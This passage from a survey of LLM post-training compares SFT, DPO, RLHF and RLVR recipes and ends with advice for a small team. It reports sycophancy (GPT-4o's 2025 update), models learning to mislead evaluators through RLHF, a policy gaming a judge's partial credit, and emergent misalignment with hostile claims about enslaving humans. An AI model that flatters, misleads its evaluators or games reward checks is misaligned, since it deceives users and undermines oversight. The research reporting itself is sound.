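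The comparison favours reinforcement learning in some ways. Reinforcement learning used about 11.8 million sampled repairs, many times more than SFT, and the researchers evaluated only one SFT run. Gemini also did the final grading, so any errors in its fact-checking would affect both the training labels and the results. Still, the model made about 63 checkable claims per answer before and after training, so it did not improve just by saying less.

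The choice of reward mattered as much as the choice of method. In an earlier version of the project, reinforcement learning with Gemma's own written grades as the reward made the model hallucinate more. The probe reward was also flawed because it gave no credit for keeping a true claim. When the detector wrongly flagged a true claim, the model kept it 29 to 44% of the time before training and almost never afterward. In one answer about a real legal case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model went on to deny knowing of the case.

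### What people's approval rewards

When the reward comes from people, it can only penalise errors they notice. Suppose labelers mark half of all wrong answers as right. Under the scoring rule above, a wrong answer then earns 1 half the time and −2 the other half, an average of −0.5. Guessing therefore has a positive expected reward at any confidence above one third, down from two thirds. If labelers miss more than two thirds of the errors, guessing has a positive expected reward at any confidence.

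People can also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed human comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training assistants. They found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which response people chose. They also tested the reward model for Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with a helpful explanation above the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeable answer higher almost half the time.

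RLHF is only part of the cause of sycophancy. The same study found it in the model before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and SFT probably contributed. People often agree with one another in ordinary text, and a demonstrator who gives in to a mistaken user teaches the model to do the same. Human comparisons also reward truthfulness to some extent, so their net effect depends on how well labelers can check an answer.

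In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

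The new model did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. Earlier versions of GPT-4o had also gone through reinforcement learning without such a severe problem, so the mixture of rewards is more likely to be the cause than reinforcement learning itself. But this is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and it did not publish an experiment that removed only the user ratings.

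### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for errors that become harder to spot after training, whereas flattery is fairly easy to spot once someone looks for it. They used models of about 7 billion parameters, trained with SFT and then PPO. The models answered questions about long stories, arguing for their answers, and wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

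| Task and source of reward | Rise in outputs that evaluators approved | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on public chat votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on judgements of such arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% |

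PPO hardly improved actual correctness, but it made the models' false arguments more consistent and their invented quotations more believable. Their faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. The programming reward came from an automatic check rather than a learned model of human judgement, but the researchers designed the check to imitate evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

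When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not PPO.

A later reanalysis found serious problems with the story experiment. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on ICLR Blogposts, reports that the training code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o classified some 86 to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened text. The reward model received none of the story. The policy learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time and argue for it. Neither model had enough of the story to identify the correct answer, so the policy could learn only to sound right.

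The reanalysis then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, PPO raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the other changes kept but the story again cut short for the policy and hidden from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain therefore came from supplying the full story. The reanalysis reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short.

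The original percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The experiment still shows what happens when the source of reward can't check the facts, as is common for labelers with a few minutes per answer. ICLR Blogposts doesn't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but it attributes the known failures in real products to ratings from ordinary users rather than paid annotators.

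### Safety training with each method

SFT has its own safety problems, which are easiest to see in reasoning models. Training on long worked solutions can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. On AttaQ, a set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.35 for questions involving deception, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size and architecture scored 0.91.

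In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared ways of repairing this. They ran SFT on three public datasets of safe reasoning, and reinforcement learning on the prompts from one of them, STAR-1, using rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2, a learned preference model.

| Further training | AttaQ safety, DeepSeek 7B | AIME 2024, DeepSeek 7B | AttaQ safety, Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
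| None | 0.37 | 46.3% | 0.73 | 74.2% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 42.6% | 0.49 | 67.6% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 39.6% | 0.75 | 60.1% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 46.9% | 0.78 | 74.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 49.5% | 0.81 | 75.2% |

Reinforcement learning gave the best result in every column, but its lead over SFT on STAR-1 was small. The difference between SFT datasets was much larger. With the DeepSeek model, STAR-1 doubled the safety score, SafeChain left it unchanged, and R2D-R1 improved it but lowered the competition maths score by almost seven points. Most of the harm that Jia and colleagues attribute to SFT thus came from particular datasets. Reinforcement learning also lowered Qwen3-8B's score on graduate science questions, from 59.5% to 58.3%, while SFT on STAR-1 raised it slightly.

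A dataset that makes one model safer may barely improve another. STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek model's safety score by 0.39 but raised that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview by only 0.02. Granite had less room to improve because it started with a higher score, but it also finished below the DeepSeek model. Jia and colleagues suggest that the gains differed because STAR-1's reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1. They found that the DeepSeek model already gave these texts a higher probability than Granite did. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by training a model on its own responses instead of another model's text. SFT on safe responses sampled from Granite itself might also avoid it, but they did not test that.

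A learned reward model graded the first safety test, AttaQ, and may favour a policy trained on another reward model. The second safety test, AIR-Bench, counted refusals, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Neither test penalised a model for refusing harmless requests.

### Narrow bad examples

SFT can make a model unsafe even when the training data has little to do with safety in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a set of open questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending dangerous actions or claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

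Two control experiments help locate the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so SFT on code does not cause it by itself. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not produce it either when the user in the examples had requested insecure code for a computer security class. That code was just as insecure, and only the reason for writing it had changed. The model seems to have learned from the original examples that it was the kind of assistant that harms its users, and then behaved that way elsewhere.

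This counts against the idea that SFT teaches only the surface features of the demonstrations. It is also a practical problem, because a developer who checks each example for offensive text could easily miss a security hole. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers produced similar broad misbehaviour with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for bad answers in a narrow area. They also found that SFT on a few hundred good examples restored a misaligned model's normal behaviour.

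## What model developers do in practice

Most of the experiments so far compare two or three methods on a small model. A company building a product can use every method at once, and its training report shows which ones it thought were worth the expense. But few companies retrain a large model without one stage to measure its effect, so a method can stay in a recipe without helping much. The companies with the strongest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also publish little about their training. Most of the detail comes from Chinese developers, NVIDIA, Meta and smaller American laboratories.

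### From one pipeline to many specialists

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) divides the published recipes into four periods. In 2022 and 2023, developers followed InstructGPT's recipe of SFT, a reward model and PPO. In 2024, open recipes such as Tülu 3 moved to SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), while closed laboratories ran many stages of RLHF. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 made RLVR the centre of the recipe. DeepSeek used a first round of SFT to prepare its base model for reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It then sampled from the resulting model, used the good samples in a second round of SFT to tidy up the results, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

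By 2026 a single large run had become expensive, and training that improved a model in one subject often made it worse in another. Many developers now train a separate specialist for each subject and combine them into one model. For V3.2, in December 2025, DeepSeek trained six specialists with reinforcement learning, combined them through SFT on their outputs, and then ran GRPO on all subjects together. For V4, in April 2026, it trained more than ten specialists and combined them by on-policy distillation, in which a specialist scores each token of the student's own responses.

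### Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash

According to Lambert and Timbers, the Chinese company Xiaomi was the first to combine specialists this way, in a model with 309 billion parameters. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says SFT activates abilities from pretraining and sets the format and style of responses. This description resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, but Xiaomi used millions of examples, while LIMA used a thousand. Xiaomi's own specialised models generated the responses in its examples.

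Xiaomi then trained specialists in areas such as programming, web search, mathematics and safety, mostly with reinforcement learning. The training included about 120,000 programming tasks and 150,000 search tasks. Automatic checks supplied the reward for answers that could be checked, with help from a language model acting as judge. For helpfulness and safety, the judge scored responses against detailed rubrics and reference answers. Human preferences therefore shaped the reward through the rubrics, whereas InstructGPT's reward model had learned from human rankings.

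| Test | Student after SFT | Best teacher | Student after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 89.3 | 93.9, trained with RL | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6, trained with RL | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2, trained with RL | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 42.5 | 51.7, trained with SFT | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | The student itself | 54.1 |
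| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | The student itself | 86.2 |

In the middle column, the best reinforcement learning specialists score 4.6 to 6.4 points higher than the SFT student. SFT had therefore already brought the model most of the way to the specialists' scores on these tests, though it used answers from specialised models that may themselves have learned through reinforcement learning. The merged student kept nearly all of the specialists' lead in mathematics and programming.

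Xiaomi's own figures contradict its claim that merging preserves the strongest teacher's performance across all domains. The student closed less than a third of its gap to the teacher on BrowseComp, and its creative writing score on Arena-Hard fell by almost four points. No specialist scored higher on writing than the student did before merging, so the training for other skills may have made its writing worse. A change of this size is hard to interpret, however, because Arena-Hard uses a language model as its judge.

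### Other ways to combine specialists

*MOPD* (2026) supports Li and colleagues' finding that on-policy distillation works best when teacher and student have a common origin. In tests with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scoring only the sampled token and scoring several likely tokens gave almost identical training curves when the teachers shared the student's origin. With an outside teacher, both versions became unstable, and the several-token version collapsed around step 18.

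NVIDIA had similar trouble with Nemotron 3 Ultra, which learned from more than ten teachers in two rounds. NVIDIA reports, in a passage Lambert read aloud on Interconnects, that it could not simply merge teachers from substantially different training pipelines. It suspects that the teacher and student reasoned differently because their SFT data differed, so the teacher was scoring text unlike its own. The mismatch arose because NVIDIA was developing the teachers and student in parallel.

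DeepSeek trained each V4 specialist with SFT and then GRPO, and used the specialists as teachers for a student model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that scoring only the sampled token gives noisy updates and often destabilises training, so DeepSeek compared the full distributions of teacher and student over more than 100,000 possible tokens. To save memory, the system stores only the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recalculates the probabilities when needed. Reflection AI did the same for Beam and found that the full comparison took about as long as scoring single tokens, so memory use is no longer a strong objection to this method for a company that can write the software.

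Other developers combine specialists without on-policy distillation, or don't use specialists at all. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 with SFT on the outputs of three specialists, followed by a final round of reinforcement learning. The Chinese model GLM-5 went through SFT and then three stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from another Chinese developer, describes using SFT on text alone to prepare the model for reinforcement learning on text and images together.

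*Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a model for semiconductor engineering that learned from four teacher models, each trained by SFT alone. The model first went through a short round of SFT, then learned from the teachers' token probabilities on its own responses. This method uses no reward, either from people or from automatic checks.

Developers with similar training recipes can still differ on the details. Timbers points out on Interconnects that the Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 reports both recommend changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, during reinforcement learning, but one recommends starting high and lowering it while the other recommends the opposite.

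### Human judgement in Beam

Reflection AI trained only two specialists for Beam. The first learned programming, reasoning and other agent tasks in the large run with verifiable rewards. The second, which Reflection AI calls the alignment teacher, learned safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness, which a program can't easily check. It learned these from a mixture of automatic checks, rubrics and a reward model calibrated to human judgements.

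SFT prepared the alignment teacher for all of this. For each principle that reinforcement learning would target, Reflection AI first added a few examples of the desired behaviour. It also worked out a formula for how fast GRPO makes a behaviour more or less common:

change in log-odds per step ≈ c × g × p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of responses that show the behaviour, and g is how far their reward exceeds that of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group. The constant c depends on the training setup, and the researchers fitted it on one completed run. Because p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half the responses show a behaviour but 0.0099 when one in a hundred does, the change is about 25 times slower for the rarer behaviour. A few SFT examples can therefore greatly reduce the amount of reinforcement learning needed. A related formula predicted the increase in reward across 318 runs with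 a correlation of 0.79, using measurements from before reinforcement learning began.

Beam's training on factual questions follows this order and resembles Goldberg's proposal for teaching a model to admit ignorance. The starting model rarely declined to answer, so Reflection AI gave it SFT examples, two thirds of them refusals to guess. It built these from samples from an earlier version of Beam, which indicated what the model was likely to know. Reinforcement learning then gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing had a higher expected score than declining only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

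An earlier, five-level version of the reward gave partial credit for hedging, and the policy learned to word its answers to exploit the judge. The simpler reward reduced the number of wrong answers but did not increase the number of right ones. Of the questions that Beam declined at its lowest reasoning effort, it answered 41% wrongly at its highest effort before this training and 12% afterwards.

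For helpfulness, Reflection AI used people mainly to check and correct an automatic judge. Every two weeks, annotators compared new responses to 200 to 300 prompts, with five people judging each pair, and rated nine qualities such as clarity, tone and focus. This is a much smaller labelling effort than Meta's for Llama 2, which collected 1.4 million comparisons. Reflection AI used the labels to calibrate the judge, a language model that then supplied the reward by comparing each response with a fixed answer to the same prompt. The fixed answer stayed in the same position for every response in a GRPO group, so any bias toward the first or second answer cancelled out.

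The repeated labelling was useful because annotators' priorities changed as the model improved. At first, they cared most about whether a response covered everything in the request. With later, stronger versions, they cared less about completeness and more about focus. A judge calibrated only on the early responses would have kept rewarding completeness.

Some of the tool-use tasks in Beam's training required it to ask a simulated user for missing information, which led it to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation. Reflection AI's researchers added penalties for this and weighted them by how often the detected faults matched human labels.

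Beam's results give a rare indication of how much each stage contributed. Successive improvements to the SFT stage raised the alignment teacher's estimated win rate against the model GLM-5.2 from about 24% to 37% before reinforcement learning began. After reinforcement learning and merging, the final model's estimated win rate was 56.5%, and human raters put it at 56.3%. Both stages evidently mattered, although merging may account for some of the later gain.

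Reflection AI rewrote the reasoning in its SFT conversation examples to be shorter and less formulaic. The score after SFT did not change, but scores rose much faster during reinforcement learning and the final model was better. A team that chose its SFT data only by the score after SFT would have missed this improvement.

To merge the two specialists, Reflection AI first ran SFT on their combined training data and on samples from both. The resulting model did not match the performance of both specialists, so Reflection AI used on-policy distillation to close the gap. The merged model learned conversation only from the alignment specialist and programming only from the other specialist. For instruction following, either specialist was equally likely to score a given response.

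### RLHF in Muse Glimmer

Meta still lists RLHF as part of its training process. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (October 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a consumer's computer. The SFT data came from both people and models, and Meta trained on each dataset about once to avoid making the model's responses too uniform. SFT taught the model to follow instructions and to use a particular format and style of reasoning.

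Meta then used on-policy distillation from Muse Spark, a much larger model, and finished with reinforcement learning. This reverses the order in MiMo-V2-Flash and Beam, where distillation follows reinforcement learning and combines its results. Meta found that distilling first consistently gave better results than going directly from SFT to reinforcement learning. The final stage combined RLHF with rewards for reasoning and for completing agent tasks.

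Human preferences also influenced Muse Glimmer through its teacher, Muse Spark. Meta collected Muse Spark's responses from many reinforcement learning and RLHF runs, kept those whose reward exceeded a threshold, and converted them into training examples. A small model can therefore benefit from human comparisons before its own RLHF begins.

The published scores do not show how much RLHF contributed compared with the other training objectives. Muse Glimmer solved 76.0% of SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 66.6% for Google's Gemma4-31B and 77.2% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Its score reflects the whole training process, including pretraining, in which it also learned from Muse Spark. Meta's decision to keep RLHF suggests that it still found the method worthwhile.

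### Lambert and Timbers on the change

Lambert and Timbers, who both worked on Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI, discussed these changes on Interconnects in June 2026. Their account is informed opinion, and what they say about closed laboratories is partly guesswork.

Lambert said that developers had replaced almost every part of the InstructGPT recipe within four years. As far as outsiders can tell, developers now use few human demonstrations for SFT. Lambert guessed that they still use some human preference data, but that synthetic data plays a much bigger role. He said that reward models still exist but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Timbers added that developers who have given up DPO now bring in preferences through the reward during reinforcement learning.

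The reports mostly support this account. Xiaomi's models wrote its SFT responses, and Beam's largest run used verifiable rewards. But Reflection AI still pays for regular human judgements, and Meta still uses some human-generated examples and RLHF. Developers now use human feedback more narrowly, mainly for conversation and other areas where automatic checks don't work.

Timbers suspects that developers dropped preference training partly because others had, without carefully testing what they would lose. He said that NVIDIA had kept a traditional RLHF stage at the end of the recipe for Nemotron 3 Super and seen "pretty massive gains" from it.

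A company's structure also affects its choice of recipe. Separate teams can train specialist models for maths and programming at the same time, which is much harder when everyone shares one reinforcement learning run. Lambert said that in complicated post-training "you really are wrangling an org chart". NVIDIA's difficulties show that the teams still have to coordinate their SFT data, or their models may not merge well.

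Timbers approved of Microsoft's conservative recipe for MAI-Thinking-1 because he had often seen teams fail after making too many changes at once. He said it was unclear how much better on-policy distillation was than SFT on the specialists' outputs. Reflection AI's experience suggests the difference can matter, but its report gives no scores for the SFT-only version.

### Recipes for smaller teams

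The Allen Institute for AI kept Tülu 3's sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR for Olmo 3. Lambert said even this was close to the limit of what the institute could organise. Adding reasoning to an existing recipe was easier than rebuilding it around reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek had, though he thinks the easier route limits how far the model can improve. He doubted DeepSeek's approach would have helped much at Olmo's sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters.

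Lambert also suggests why DPO still helped Olmo. Olmo's SFT data came largely from Qwen and DeepSeek models, whose responses differ a good deal from what Olmo's base model would write. SFT on such text leaves minor flaws, and DPO removes some of them. Large laboratories generate more of their SFT data with their own models, so they have fewer of these flaws to remove. If this hypothesis is right, it would explain why a method can be useful to a small team after leading developers have abandoned it.

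The strongest available model may not be the best source of SFT data. In his note on distillation, Lambert says that open projects, including Olmo, have struggled to improve their recipes by switching to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model is often the better teacher.

Limite 1B is a maths model built by a small team. Prignano and colleagues first trained it on 5.5 million solutions from a 3-billion-parameter teacher model, so that it learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to the 32 most likely tokens at each position. They then ran DPO for only 140 updates, on about 18,000 existing preference pairs that the Allen Institute for AI had used for Olmo 3, so they didn't have to pay for any comparisons.

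Three runs of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards followed, totalling 461 updates. By the end of the second run, the reward had stopped rising and the model was still weak in some areas of mathematics. Prignano and colleagues believed that reinforcement learning mostly strengthened what the model could already do, so they used two short rounds of SFT to add what was missing. They mixed in the model's own solutions to limit drift, then averaged the weights from before and after SFT to keep the benefits of both. The resulting model is excellent at competition problems but unreliable elsewhere, and may answer an ordinary request as if it were a maths problem.

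Lambert gives more general advice in *Q&A 3*, part of his course on post-training. In his view, SFT is the foundation and uses computing power very efficiently, while reinforcement learning improves a model further on harder problems and adapts it to the software it will work with. He thinks developers can still make great models mostly with SFT if their data is good. For companies thinking of training on records of their own work, he recommends building evaluations first and expecting any meaningful effort to cost at least millions. A team with one server should therefore choose a much narrower goal.

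### A decision for a team with one server

Suppose a company wants an open model with 8 billion parameters to draft replies to customers. It has 4,000 replies that its staff wrote and one server with eight 80 GB GPUs. By the earlier estimates, SFT needs 128 GB of memory, DPO 144 GB, and GRPO with a reward model of the same size 160 GB, before activations and text generation. The server has 640 GB, so the choice of method doesn't depend on memory.

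The team should set aside 500 of the customer messages for testing and try an untuned model with a few good replies in the prompt. If that isn't enough, the team can run SFT on the other 3,500. At 500 tokens per reply, three passes and 40% of top speed, training takes about ten minutes of GPU time, or a little over one minute across all eight GPUs. This is short enough to repeat many times, removing poor replies and adding examples for common failures.

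If staff still dislike the tone or length of the drafts, training on comparisons between drafts may help. Judging 2,000 pairs at a minute each would take 33 hours. DPO is the sensible method, because Gao and colleagues found that reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Even DPO could make the model worse, as it did with a few hundred human comparisons in Banerjee and colleagues' summarisation tests. Staff should therefore compare the DPO and SFT models' drafts for the 500 test messages without knowing which model wrote each. With 500 comparisons, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, so a 52% win rate for DPO would not justify switching to it.

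Reinforcement learning makes more sense if the remaining errors are ones that a program can detect, such as a wrong order number or refund amount. The team can start with rejection sampling, which takes less compute. Eight drafts for each of the 3,500 messages come to 14 million tokens, which the server could generate in about 15 minutes at 2,000 tokens per second on each GPU. The team can then run SFT on the drafts that pass the check.

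GRPO could then also use the failed drafts, but only for messages where some drafts pass and others fail. If the model passes half the time on every message, a group of eight drafts almost always contains both passes and failures. If it already passes 95% of the time, about two thirds of the groups contain no failures, so the model learns nothing from them. In that case, the team would do better to collect harder messages before trying reinforcement learning.
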